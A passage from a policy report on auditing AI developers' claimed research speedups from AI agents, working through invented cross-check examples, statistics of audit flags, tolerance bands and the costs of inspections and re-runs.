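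The proof is reliable only if the numbers the developer commits to are accurate. A cloud company could commit to the total instead, which would stop the developer from shrinking or inflating it. But the developer would still decide which jobs count as agent work. If it labeled agent jobs as reinforcement learning, it could pass the proof with a false agent share of 5%. To catch this, an auditor would still have to inspect a random sample of jobs, which requires some of the access the proof was supposed to replace.

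### Legal routes to the data

Laws could require developers to share some of this data, but current laws mostly cover safety plans and incidents. As Chan and colleagues note, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use" of their models. A developer can comply without publishing how it divides its compute. It may also redact trade secrets, but it must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later compare the redacted and full versions. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on published safety plans and incident reports.

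The European Union can get compute figures more directly. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the compute used in training and give that documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. The European Commission can fine a company for incorrect or misleading answers. The documented figure could replace a rough estimate of training compute in the residual. However, the documentation covers individual models, so it would not normally show how many chips run experiments or research agents.

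Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028. If those audits cover a developer's compliance with its own safety policy, they would include Anthropic's speedup figure, because its policy sets a threshold of doubled progress. The White House accord that Anthropic signed in September 2026 also calls for outside auditors, but it is voluntary, so a company could refuse to open its records without breaking any law.

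IFP recommends that Congress require transparency about the risks of automated AI research and protect whistleblowers. Whistleblowers could be especially useful for exposing false labels, because the staff who label the jobs know what the chips are doing, just as some of WorldCom's accountants knew which entries were false.

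## Overstatement and understatement: a full cross-check worked through

Most audits will start from the figures a developer declares. The two developers in this section and all their figures are invented. Each claims a progress multiplier but reported no measurable speedup a year ago. "Research compute" excludes final training runs.

| Developer A (invented) | A year ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet, in H100-equivalents | 400,000 | 600,000 |
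| Research compute, in H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Agents' share of research compute | 3% | 3% |
| Researchers | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Researchers' time on meetings and planning | 20% | 20% |
| Experiments run in the year | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Best model's capability score | 144 | 158 |
| Claimed speedup | None | 2x |

| Developer B (invented) | A year ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet, in H100-equivalents | 400,000 | 600,000 |
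| Research compute, in H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Agents' share of research compute | 3% | 20% |
| Researchers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Researchers' time on meetings and planning | 20% | 35% |
| Experiments run in the year | 40,000 | 160,000 |
| Share of experiments that agents launched | 10% | 70% |
| Best released model's capability score | 144 | 156 |
| Best unreleased model's capability score | None | 166 |
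| Claimed speedup | None | 1.1x |

Both developers' scores had been rising 14 points a year. Cloud companies sent their bills directly to the auditor, and the bills match the fleets both developers reported, so both pass the first check.

### The checks on Developer A

With Greenblatt's exponents, a 2x speedup in overall progress requires a labor acceleration of 5.3x. Developer A's agents use 3% of its 150,000 H100-equivalents, or 4,500. If each agent needs 10, that is enough for 450 agents. Working around the clock, they put in as many hours as 1,350 researchers, so total labor is 1.9 times what the 1,500 staff supply. After the loss from parallel work (λ = 0.7), this equals a serial acceleration of about 1.6x, and overall progress runs about 1.2 times as fast. A 2x speedup would need about 49,000 H100-equivalents for agents, 11 times what A's agents use now.

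This is not enough to reject the claim. Under the most generous assumptions in the earlier calculation, where an agent-hour is worth three researcher-hours, 1,500 researchers would need only about 3,150 H100-equivalents for a 2x speedup. A's records could also be incomplete, as OpenAI says its figures on coding agents cover most but not all use. However, A's records would have to miss about nine tenths of its agent use to close the gap.

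The time records show that meetings and planning, which AI does not speed up, took 20% of researchers' time in both years. This implies a labor acceleration of 1x, or no speedup. If the staff had become 5.3 times as fast, that share should have risen to about 46%, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between work that AI speeds up and work that it doesn't.

The auditor can learn little about A from the number of experiments. Each researcher ran 40 in both years, but compute per researcher also stayed at 100 H100-equivalents, so they could not have run more experiments of the same size.

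The result of the score check depends on when the speedup began. If A had worked at twice the old pace all year, its best model should score 172, but it scores 158. If the pace rose steadily from 1x to 2x, the expected score is 165, and the 7-point gap still exceeds the 5 points that error in one model's score could explain. But if new methods also take six months to reach a finished model, the expected score is about 160, close enough to 158 that A could be telling the truth. If so, its models should rise more than 5 points above the old trend within four more months.

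### The checks on Developer B

B runs 3,000 agents on 30,000 H100-equivalents, and they work as many hours as 9,000 researchers. Total labor is 10 times what the staff supply, and the serial acceleration is about 5x. The agents also use a fifth of the chips that could have run experiments, which reduces research output by about 10%. Overall progress would then be 1.8 times as fast as without AI, but B reports 1.1x. The two figures agree if an agent-hour is worth only a tenth of a researcher's hour, so the auditor should ask B how it values its agents' work.

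Time records suggest a smaller speedup. Meetings and planning rose from 20% to 35% of researchers' time, which implies a labor acceleration between 1.75x and 3.1x, depending on the elasticity. After accounting for the loss of experiment compute, overall progress would be 1.15 to 1.45 times as fast. The lower figure is too close to B's claim to be evidence against it.

Experiments per researcher rose from 40 to 160. The compute for experiments grew only 1.24-fold, so the average experiment shrank to about a third of its old size. If a sample of B's log shows that 30% of last year's experiments and 60% of this year's crashed or repeated earlier work, then the number of experiments with new results rose from 28,000 to 64,000, or 2.3-fold. Small experiments may teach less than large ones, so this does not mean that research was 2.3 times as fast, but it is a large increase for a company that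 reports a 1.1x speedup.

B's released models would not raise suspicion. At 1.1 times the old pace, its best model should score 159.4, but its best released model scores 156. An outside tester who could see only that model might even conclude that B had overstated its speedup. B's unreleased model scores 166, which is 6.6 points above the prediction and corresponds to 1.6 times the old pace. In its June publication, Anthropic makes the related point that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development.

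| Check | Developer A, which claims 2x | Developer B, which claims 1.1x |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet against cloud bills | Agrees | Agrees |
| Agents' inference | Implies about 1.2x | Implies about 1.8x |
| Researchers' time | Implies 1x | Implies 1.15x to 1.45x |
| Experiments per researcher | Unchanged, inconclusive | Four times as many |
| Best released model | Up to 14 points too low | 3.4 points too low, within the error |
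| Best unreleased model | None declared | 6.6 points too high |

### What each mismatch could mean

None of these results proves misreporting, since each has at least one innocent explanation. The table lists common patterns with the evidence that could distinguish between the explanations.

| Pattern | What it suggests | Innocent explanation | Next evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| High claim, flat agent inference | Overstatement | Agents moved to a cheaper model, or security rules limited them | Tokens processed each month, by model |
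| High claim, unchanged use of researchers' time | Overstatement | AI sped up planning as much as coding | Dated records of a few whole projects |
| High claim, scores on the old trend | Overstatement | New methods have not reached a finished model | Scores of models still in training |
| Low claim, rising agent share of compute | Understatement | Agents proved less useful than the developer expected | Success rates, and managers' reasons for the split |
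| Low claim, agents launch most experiments | Understatement | People choose the experiments and agents only start them | Compute for AI-designed and human-designed experiments |
| Low claim, strong unreleased model | Understatement | The training run was unusually large | Training compute compared with the previous model |
| Developer's index bends, public index does not | Overstatement, or hidden models | The two indices use different tests | A fixed set of tests on all internal models, run by outsiders |

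Security rules can greatly change inference and training records. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence of dangerous hacking skills. In the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analyzed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week. Its researchers moved other work onto the freed chips, offsetting about 85% of the drop. An auditor looking only at the total would have seen little change, while one looking only at Astra might have thought that research had collapsed.

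Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) recommend in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that developers publish the comparison between AI-designed and human-designed experiments. It would help with Developer B, whose agents may have launched 70% of the experiments without choosing any of them. Chan and colleagues also propose that companies list which actions their agents may take without human approval. If B's agents are allowed to start large experiments without approval, the innocent explanation is weaker, although Chan and colleagues warn that written permissions may not match what happens in practice.

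Anthropic's Mythos models are a real example similar to the case in the table's last row. Fist and colleagues note that Epoch AI's public index still showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

Companies often test and use models internally before release, so a strong unreleased model does not prove that the developer is hiding something. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it. But they expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because a release could help competitors. Outsiders may therefore be unable to test the models most relevant to a speedup claim.

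For B, the size of the training run could settle the question. If the unreleased model used three times the compute that the trend predicts, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, the extra compute explains 4.8 of the 6.6 excess points. The remaining 1.8 points are within the error, so the score would be consistent with a 1.1x speedup.

### Why inputs expose understatement and scores expose overstatement

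A developer that overstates its speedup has to account for progress that never happened. It can easily make its inputs match its claim by running agents on useless work. To raise its agents' share of research compute from 3% to 20%, Developer A would have to give them another 25,500 H100-equivalents. At $2.50 an hour each, these would cost about $560 million for a year, or about $11 million for a single week if the auditor measured only that week and A knew which one it was.

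Scores are much harder to fake if outsiders choose and run the tests. To match its claim, A would need 14 more points, a year of progress at its old pace. Scores are therefore better evidence against an overstated claim, even though they arrive late. Inputs can still expose a very large overstatement, such as a 5x claim without enough inference compute to support it.

A developer that understates its speedup has to hide progress it has made. It can hide scores by delaying a release, but its agents still need chips, and cloud companies know how many it uses in total. Relabeling the agents' work, as WorldCom relabeled its line costs, does not reduce that total.

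A rise in inputs can also reveal an undisclosed model. On the day OpenAI published its report on research acceleration, the programmer Willison (2026) noticed that the median researcher's daily spending on agents had stayed around $150 to $165 into July, then climbed to roughly $600 by late August. His best guess was that staff had gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. He had no inside evidence, and a higher price per token could explain some of the rise, but an auditor could use the chart to decide which weeks to ask about.

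### How often a flag is right

Suppose that 10% of reported AI research speedups are misreported, and that a cross-check flags 70% of those and 15% of the accurate ones. Out of 1,000 reported speedups, the check flags 70 of the 100 that are misreported and 135 of the 900 that are accurate. Only 70 of the 205 flags, or about one in three, are correct.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common misreporting is. It would be two thirds if 30% of reports were misreported, and less than one tenth if only 2% were. A pass is more conclusive than a flag. Of the 795 reports that pass, 30 are misreported, so passing lowers the chance that a report is misreported from 10% to under 4%.

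The same problem arises when software checks the numbers in research papers written by AI agents. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a method for tracing numbers to the recorded runs that produced them. The method certified 85 claims, and human judges agreed that 78 of them (92%) were traceable. But it could certify only about a quarter of the claims, and treating the rest as false would have rejected more correct claims than incorrect ones.

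A second check helps only if its errors have different causes from the first check's. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first, and the auditor acts only when a report fails both.

| Checks that fail | Misreported, of 100 | Honest, of 900 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 70 | 135 | 34% |
| Two independent checks | 49 | 20 | 71% |
| Two checks that share some data | 60 | 81 | 42% |
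| Two checks that always agree | 70 | 135 | 34% |

In the third row, the second check repeats 60% of the first check's false alarms and 85% of its correct flags. This might happen if both checks use the same compute figure.

Requiring two independent failed checks more than doubles the share of flags that are correct, but it misses 51 of the 100 misreported cases instead of 30. An auditor can avoid much of that loss by asking a question after the first failed check and opening the developer's records after the second.

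For Developer A, the time records come from staff computers and the scores from the model itself, so the two checks are close to independent. The inference check adds less, since its result was consistent with an honest claim under generous assumptions. For Developer B, the agents' share of compute and the number of experiments both come from the cluster scheduler. A labeling error there could distort both, so the auditor should treat them as little more than one failed check. The unreleased model's score is separate evidence.

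The number of false alarms would be manageable. If the five leading developers each filed four reports a year, the auditor would expect about four flags, fewer than three of them false. But repeated reports from one developer are not independent, so an honest developer with an unusual way of labeling its compute could fail the same check every quarter.

### Who sets the tolerance bands

Whoever sets the tolerance band can weaken the check by making the band too wide. A wide band would benefit a developer, and also an auditor that wanted to be rehired. A government body has less reason to favor the developer. Fist and colleagues recommend that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, write guidelines for managing rapid AI progress, with input from AI companies, chip makers and evaluators such as METR. The guidelines would include thresholds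 for unacceptable risk and "if-then" commitments, under which reaching a threshold triggers an agreed response. CAISI could set the bands for cross-checks in the same process.

Thresholds should be more public than tolerance bands. A developer has to know that a 2x speedup brings new safety duties to plan for them. But if it also knows that the auditor ignores score differences below 5 points, it can choose a false claim that stays within that band. With an old trend of 14 points a year, Developer A could report a speedup of up to 1.35x without having made any real gain, and its expected score after a year would be 4.9 points too high. A developer with a true speedup of 1.5x could report 1.15x and stay within the same band.

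The auditor can make misreporting harder to hide in three ways. First, it can carry the difference forward from year to year. A false claim of 1.35x would be 9.8 points off after two years, but would go undetected every year if the auditor reset the comparison annually. Second, the auditor can choose the cutoff at random, say between 3 and 7 points, and give a witness a hash of it before the report arrives, so that the developer doesn't know the cutoff and the auditor can't change it after seeing the result. Third, the auditor can check whether small differences keep falling on the same side of the expected value. If honest errors are equally likely to fall on either side, five in a row on the same side would happen by chance only one time in 16. A bias in the auditor's own formula could also produce that pattern, so it is a reason to check the formula as well as the developer.

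The rules can be fair even if the cutoffs are secret, as long as the auditor publishes what happens after a failed check. Fist and colleagues compare spot checks on AI computing to tax audits, where the possibility of an audit deters cheating without anyone examining every receipt.

### What a mismatch should trigger

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, which Ronald Bodkin and two colleagues published in October 2026, found that Anthropic and OpenAI both report how much AI contributes to their research, but that neither has proposed levels at which those metrics would trigger limits. Anthropic's threshold at doubled progress applies to the company's overall conclusion, and a rise in the share of work that Claude leads from 26% to 60%, for example, would not automatically trigger any action.

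One reason is that some researchers distrust fixed limits. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, one of whom argued that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the risk that worries people. This objection is strong against a limit that stops research automatically, but weaker against a trigger that only requires the developer to answer a question, because a badly placed trigger then wastes some staff time.

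The paper proposes consequences that increase in steps. Auditors would ask staff to explain a piece of research without help from AI. If the staff could not, work on it would stop until they could, and repeated failures would suspend the team's right to release anything. Speedup reports could be handled similarly. One failed check would require a written explanation, and a second, using a separate source, would let the auditor open the underlying records. A mismatch that remained unexplained would go to a regulator if it could change a safety decision.

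METR already grades problems this way in its reviews of Anthropic. It calls a problem minor if it is very unlikely to change a report's main conclusion, significant if it adds real uncertainty, and critical if it is likely to affect the conclusion. By that standard, Developer B's mismatch may be more urgent, assuming B has a safety threshold at 2x. B's report of 1.1x appears to leave a wide margin below the threshold, but the auditor's evidence leaves a smaller one, because the unreleased model's score implies a pace of 1.6x, or 1.9x with another 5 points added for possible error. Developer A has already reported reaching 2x, so its safety duties would apply even if the claim turned out to be false, and its mismatch matters more to investors.

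Triggers also have to fire early enough to be useful. Chan and colleagues warn that many of their metrics measure automation that has already happened, so there may be little time left to respond once they look worrying. Delaney and colleagues note that California and New York require developers to report on risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. OpenAI's median spending on agents roughly quadrupled in about two months during summer 2026, so the rise could have been over before it appeared in a quarterly report. A rule requiring an explanation whenever agent use per researcher doubled within a month would probably have led to questions in August, before the new model's release.

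## What the checks would cost

An auditor who opens a developer's records after a failed check needs staff, software and sometimes chips. The table lists the checks roughly from cheapest to most expensive for a developer with 1,000 researchers and 600,000 H100-equivalents. The dollar amounts are rough estimates that assume a skilled analyst, engineer or auditor costs $500,000 a year. Chan and colleagues rated how feasible each of their metrics would be to collect but gave no dollar figures.

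| Check | Feasibility (Chan and colleagues) | Rough cost | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside estimates from public data | Not rated | $0.1 million a year | Research institutes and their donors |
| Capital share | High | $0.1 million a year, together with the next row | Developer |
| Headcount and compute split | Moderate to high | Included above | Developer |
| Staff survey | High | $0.1–0.5 million a year | Developer, mostly in staff time |
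| Tamper-evident log | Not rated | $1 million in the first year | Developer |
| Software that classifies workloads | Not rated separately | $1 million in the first year | Developer |
| On-site inspection | Not rated | $1 million each | Auditor's funders and the developer |
| Re-running 0.1% of all work | Not rated | $10.5 million a year | Developer, in chips |

### From public data to on-site auditors

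One analyst could cover the five leading developers, at about $100,000 per developer. Some estimates require only a single division. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's 2025 research and development expenses at $19 billion, including about $8 billion for compute, so its capital share was about 42%. This figure is rough because research expenses can also include stock awards.

Developers already have better versions of these figures. Chan and colleagues rate capital share as highly feasible to measure because companies track research spending for budgets and taxes, and personnel departments already count staff by role and salary. Ten weeks of an accountant's time a year would cost about $100,000.

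A survey costs little to run but takes up researchers' time. If 1,000 people spend half an hour on it every quarter, that adds up to 2,000 hours a year, about one person's working year, or $500,000. Surveying a random 200 would cut that to $100,000 and reduce the survey fatigue that Chan and colleagues warn about. Tracking how researchers spend their time is harder. Chan and colleagues rate it only moderately feasible because someone has to write the software and settle the privacy questions.

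A tamper-evident log needs very little computing. If Anthropic logged all 370 decisions a second that its agents made in August 2026, at one kilobyte each, the log would grow by about 12 terabytes a year. Storing a year's entries for another year would cost about $3,500 at $25 per terabyte per month. Most of the expense is engineering, such as giving agents their own accounts and connecting the scheduler to the experiment tracker. Two engineers could plausibly do this in a year.

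Developers probably track total compute closely, but splitting it by purpose requires new software. Chan and colleagues suggest one classifier to label jobs submitted to the chips and another to label agents' logs. Anthropic already has a system that reviews its agents' transcripts, so the second classifier might cost it less than it would cost a developer starting from scratch.

METR's assessment of Anthropic's speedup took the equivalent of two and a half people working for eleven weeks. An inspection of that size would cost about $260,000 in labor. The developer's staff would also have to find records, answer questions and check what may leave the building, and experience with financial audits suggests that this could cost more than the inspectors do.

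Chan and colleagues also rate a randomized trial on the developer's own staff as moderately feasible. The trial uses more research labor if the claimed speedup is real. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 researchers give up AI for two weeks. The developer loses about 0.14% of its yearly research labor if AI makes them four times as fast, and about 0.03% if AI makes them only 1.2 times as fast.

### Re-running experiments

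At $2 each per hour, running 600,000 H100-equivalents for a year costs about $10.5 billion. Re-running 0.1% of that work costs about $10.5 million and uses 600 H100-equivalents for a year.

The price per hour could be much higher or lower. From October 2026, Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for chips that Epoch AI counts as around 280,000 H100-equivalents, or about $4.50 an hour each. At that rate, the re-runs would cost $24 million. Epoch AI suggests that Google DeepMind's own chips may cost it less than $1 an hour, and the re-runs would then cost less than $5.3 million.

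Re-running 0.1% of the work costs about 0.1% of the compute bill, whatever the price of compute. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so re-running 0.1% of its work would cost about $50 million. Excluding the compute that serves customers, which was about half of the total in 2025, would roughly halve the cost.

An auditor can get most of the benefit for far less money by repeating random samples, because the chance of catching false entries hardly depends on the log's size. Suppose each sample is a 1,000-chip-hour segment of a job and costs $2,000 to repeat.

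| Segments re-run | Cost | Smallest share of false compute caught 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | $118,000 | 5% |
| 299 | $598,000 | 1% |
| 5,256 | $10.5 million | 0.06% |

Spending the last $10 million would achieve very little, since hiding 1% of research compute would barely change a claimed speedup. These figures assume that a re-run always exposes a false entry and that the developer saves copies of its work during each job, so that an auditor can start in the middle. Without these copies, the auditor would have to repeat whole jobs. Repeating a job that ran on 1,000 chips for a month costs about $1.5 million, and repeating 59 of them would cost $86 million.

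### What other fields pay

Large companies pay little for financial audits relative to their revenue. FERF's *Audit Fees Hold Firm, Relationships Are Evolving*, a survey by a research foundation for finance executives, found that companies with more than $5 billion in revenue paid 0.057% of it in audit fees for 2024, while those with between $1 billion and $5 billion paid 0.116%. The median fee among S&P 500 companies was $7.96 million. At the 0.057% rate, a developer with $45 billion in revenue, roughly Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2026, would pay about $26 million. That is far more than the cost of any check in the table except re-running, though a financial audit covers the whole company.

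Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law that followed the Enron and WorldCom frauds, is a closer comparison because it concerns record-keeping. Managers must assess their company's internal controls, the procedures that prevent or catch accounting errors, and at larger companies an outside auditor must give an opinion on those controls. SEC (2009) surveyed finance executives and found that companies subject to both requirements spent an average of $2.33 million a year on compliance after reforms in 2007, down from $2.87 million before. Of the later figure, $652,000 went to the auditor, and the largest part was the companies' own labor.

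These companies therefore spent about $2.60 on other compliance costs for every dollar they paid the auditor. If the same ratio applied to METR's assessment, the total would be about $940,000, which is the basis for the $1 million in the table. The ratio may be too high for AI developers, because some section 404 spending pays for controls that a well-run company would want anyway.

More recent figures are similar. The US Government Accountability Office's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company first needed the outside opinion, though the sample was too small to represent all public companies. The report also cites a survey in which companies with more than $10 billion in revenue spent about $1.8 million a year on their own compliance work. Companies with one location spent about $700,000, and those with ten or more spent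 about $1.6 million. A developer that rents chips from several cloud companies might similarly pay more for an audit than one that runs a single large site.

Audits of internal controls often fail to give warning. GAO describes a study of companies that later had to correct unreliable accounts, in which auditors had criticized the internal controls of only 34% beforehand. The rest had received favorable opinions, which the auditors revised only after the problem became public. An audit that confirms a developer has a good logging system could miss false reports in the same way, so auditors should spend part of their budget on examining records and re-running jobs.

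Nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether countries divert nuclear material to weapons, show what a permanent inspectorate costs. The IAEA's *Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget for 2026* puts the safeguards part at €172.4 million, about 39% of the €442.1 million regular budget in the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*. An inspectorate for five AI developers would have far fewer sites to inspect and could be much smaller.

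The IAEA also shows the risk of relying on governments to pay. According to an EU statement on the agency's 2025 accounts, members still owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of that year's regular contributions. An inspectorate for AI could instead collect a levy from developers in advance, so that they could not withhold it after an unwelcome finding. A levy of 0.02% on OpenAI's planned 2026 compute spending would raise $10 million.

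### Costs other than money

Delaying a release could cost a developer far more than the audit. Suppose a developer with $45 billion in annual revenue expects a new model to add 10%. Holding the model back for four weeks would cost it about $350 million. Routine speedup checks can avoid this loss by running while releases go ahead. A delay makes sense only if an unexplained mismatch could change a safety decision, because the delay then gives the developer and the regulator time to respond.

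Audits can also discourage research. In testimony to Congress, Allen (2025) described evidence that outside audits of internal controls may lead young companies to invest less in innovation and produce less of it. Allen added that these indirect effects may not depend on a company's size, so exempting small companies may not remove them. Cross-checks could limit the problem by covering only developers that use more than a set amount of compute and by using records they already keep.

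Leaks are another possible cost. If an audit created a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a leak that saved a rival $5 billion in research, the expected loss would be $5 million a year, more than the auditors' pay. Sending in auditors only when a cheaper check fails would lower the expected loss.

Qualified auditors may be the scarcest resource. They have to understand frontier research well enough to judge whether an experiment was useful, yet have no stake in the developer. People with these skills can usually earn more working for a developer.

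METR's speedup assessment took about 1,100 hours, assuming a 40-hour week. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that its auditors spent 8,000 hours in 2024 on testing internal controls alone, up from 3,000 in 2012. METR's assessment was small by that standard, and it addressed a much harder question. Repeating it every quarter at five developers would take about 12 full-time people. If evaluators could not work at two developers at once, it would take at least 13 people, and more if each developer had a permanent team like METR's six people at Anthropic.

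A larger pool of auditors would also create competition. FERF reports that one company cut its audit fee by 25% to 30% through formal bidding, even though it kept the same auditor. For speedup checks, a regulator should decide which firms may bid, so that a developer cannot choose the least thorough one.

### Where the money does most

Auditors can save most of the cost by screening every report cheaply and inspecting only the ones that fail. The screen would compare the claim with headcount, the compute split, capital share, cloud bills and the scores outsiders get when they test the developer's models. Suppose the screen costs $100,000 per report and an inspection with 59 re-run segments costs $1 million.

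The earlier example assumed that 10% of reports were inaccurate, and that a check flagged 70% of those and 15% of the accurate ones. The table uses those rates for the screen and assumes that inspectors find 90% of the misreporting in the reports they inspect.

| Approach, for 1,000 reports | Inspections | Total cost | Misreports found | Cost per misreport found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect every report | 1,000 | $1,000 million | 90 | $11 million |
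| Screen, then inspect the flagged reports | 205 | $305 million | 63 | $4.8 million |
| Also inspect a random tenth of those that pass | 285 | $385 million | 66 | $5.9 million |

Screening costs less than half as much per case of misreporting found as inspecting every report. For five developers filing four reports a year, the checks would cost about $6 million in total with screening, compared with $20 million if auditors inspected every report. Screening would also reduce the inspection work from 12 full-time people to two or three.

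Randomly inspecting reports that pass the screen finds few extra cases of misreporting, at about $29 million per case. These inspections are worth the money only if they deter developers from tailoring their figures to the screen. Inspecting a tenth of passing reports may be more than deterrence requires.

Screening's cost advantage depends mainly on how much misreporting the screen catches. If it caught less than about 26%, inspecting every report would cost less per case found, and a developer that knew the formulas could push the rate that low. The 90% success rate for inspections matters less. If inspections found only 34% of misreporting, the share that early warnings caught in the study GAO cites, both approaches would cost about 2.6 times as much per case, but screening would still be cheaper.

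Tamper-evident logging should start before any of this, even if nobody inspects the log for years, because later comparisons need the baseline it records. The logging costs about as much as one inspection. Classifying workloads can wait until the auditor has tested the developer's existing categories on a sample of jobs.

Screening first also misses more cases. In the example, inspecting every report finds 27 more cases and costs $695 million more, or about $26 million per extra case. Screening is the better choice if a missed case does less damage than that. A false claim that mostly misleads investors could do more or less than $26 million of damage. But an understated speedup that keeps a developer below a safety threshold could easily do more, so auditors should inspect every report that puts a developer near such a threshold, even if it passes the screen.
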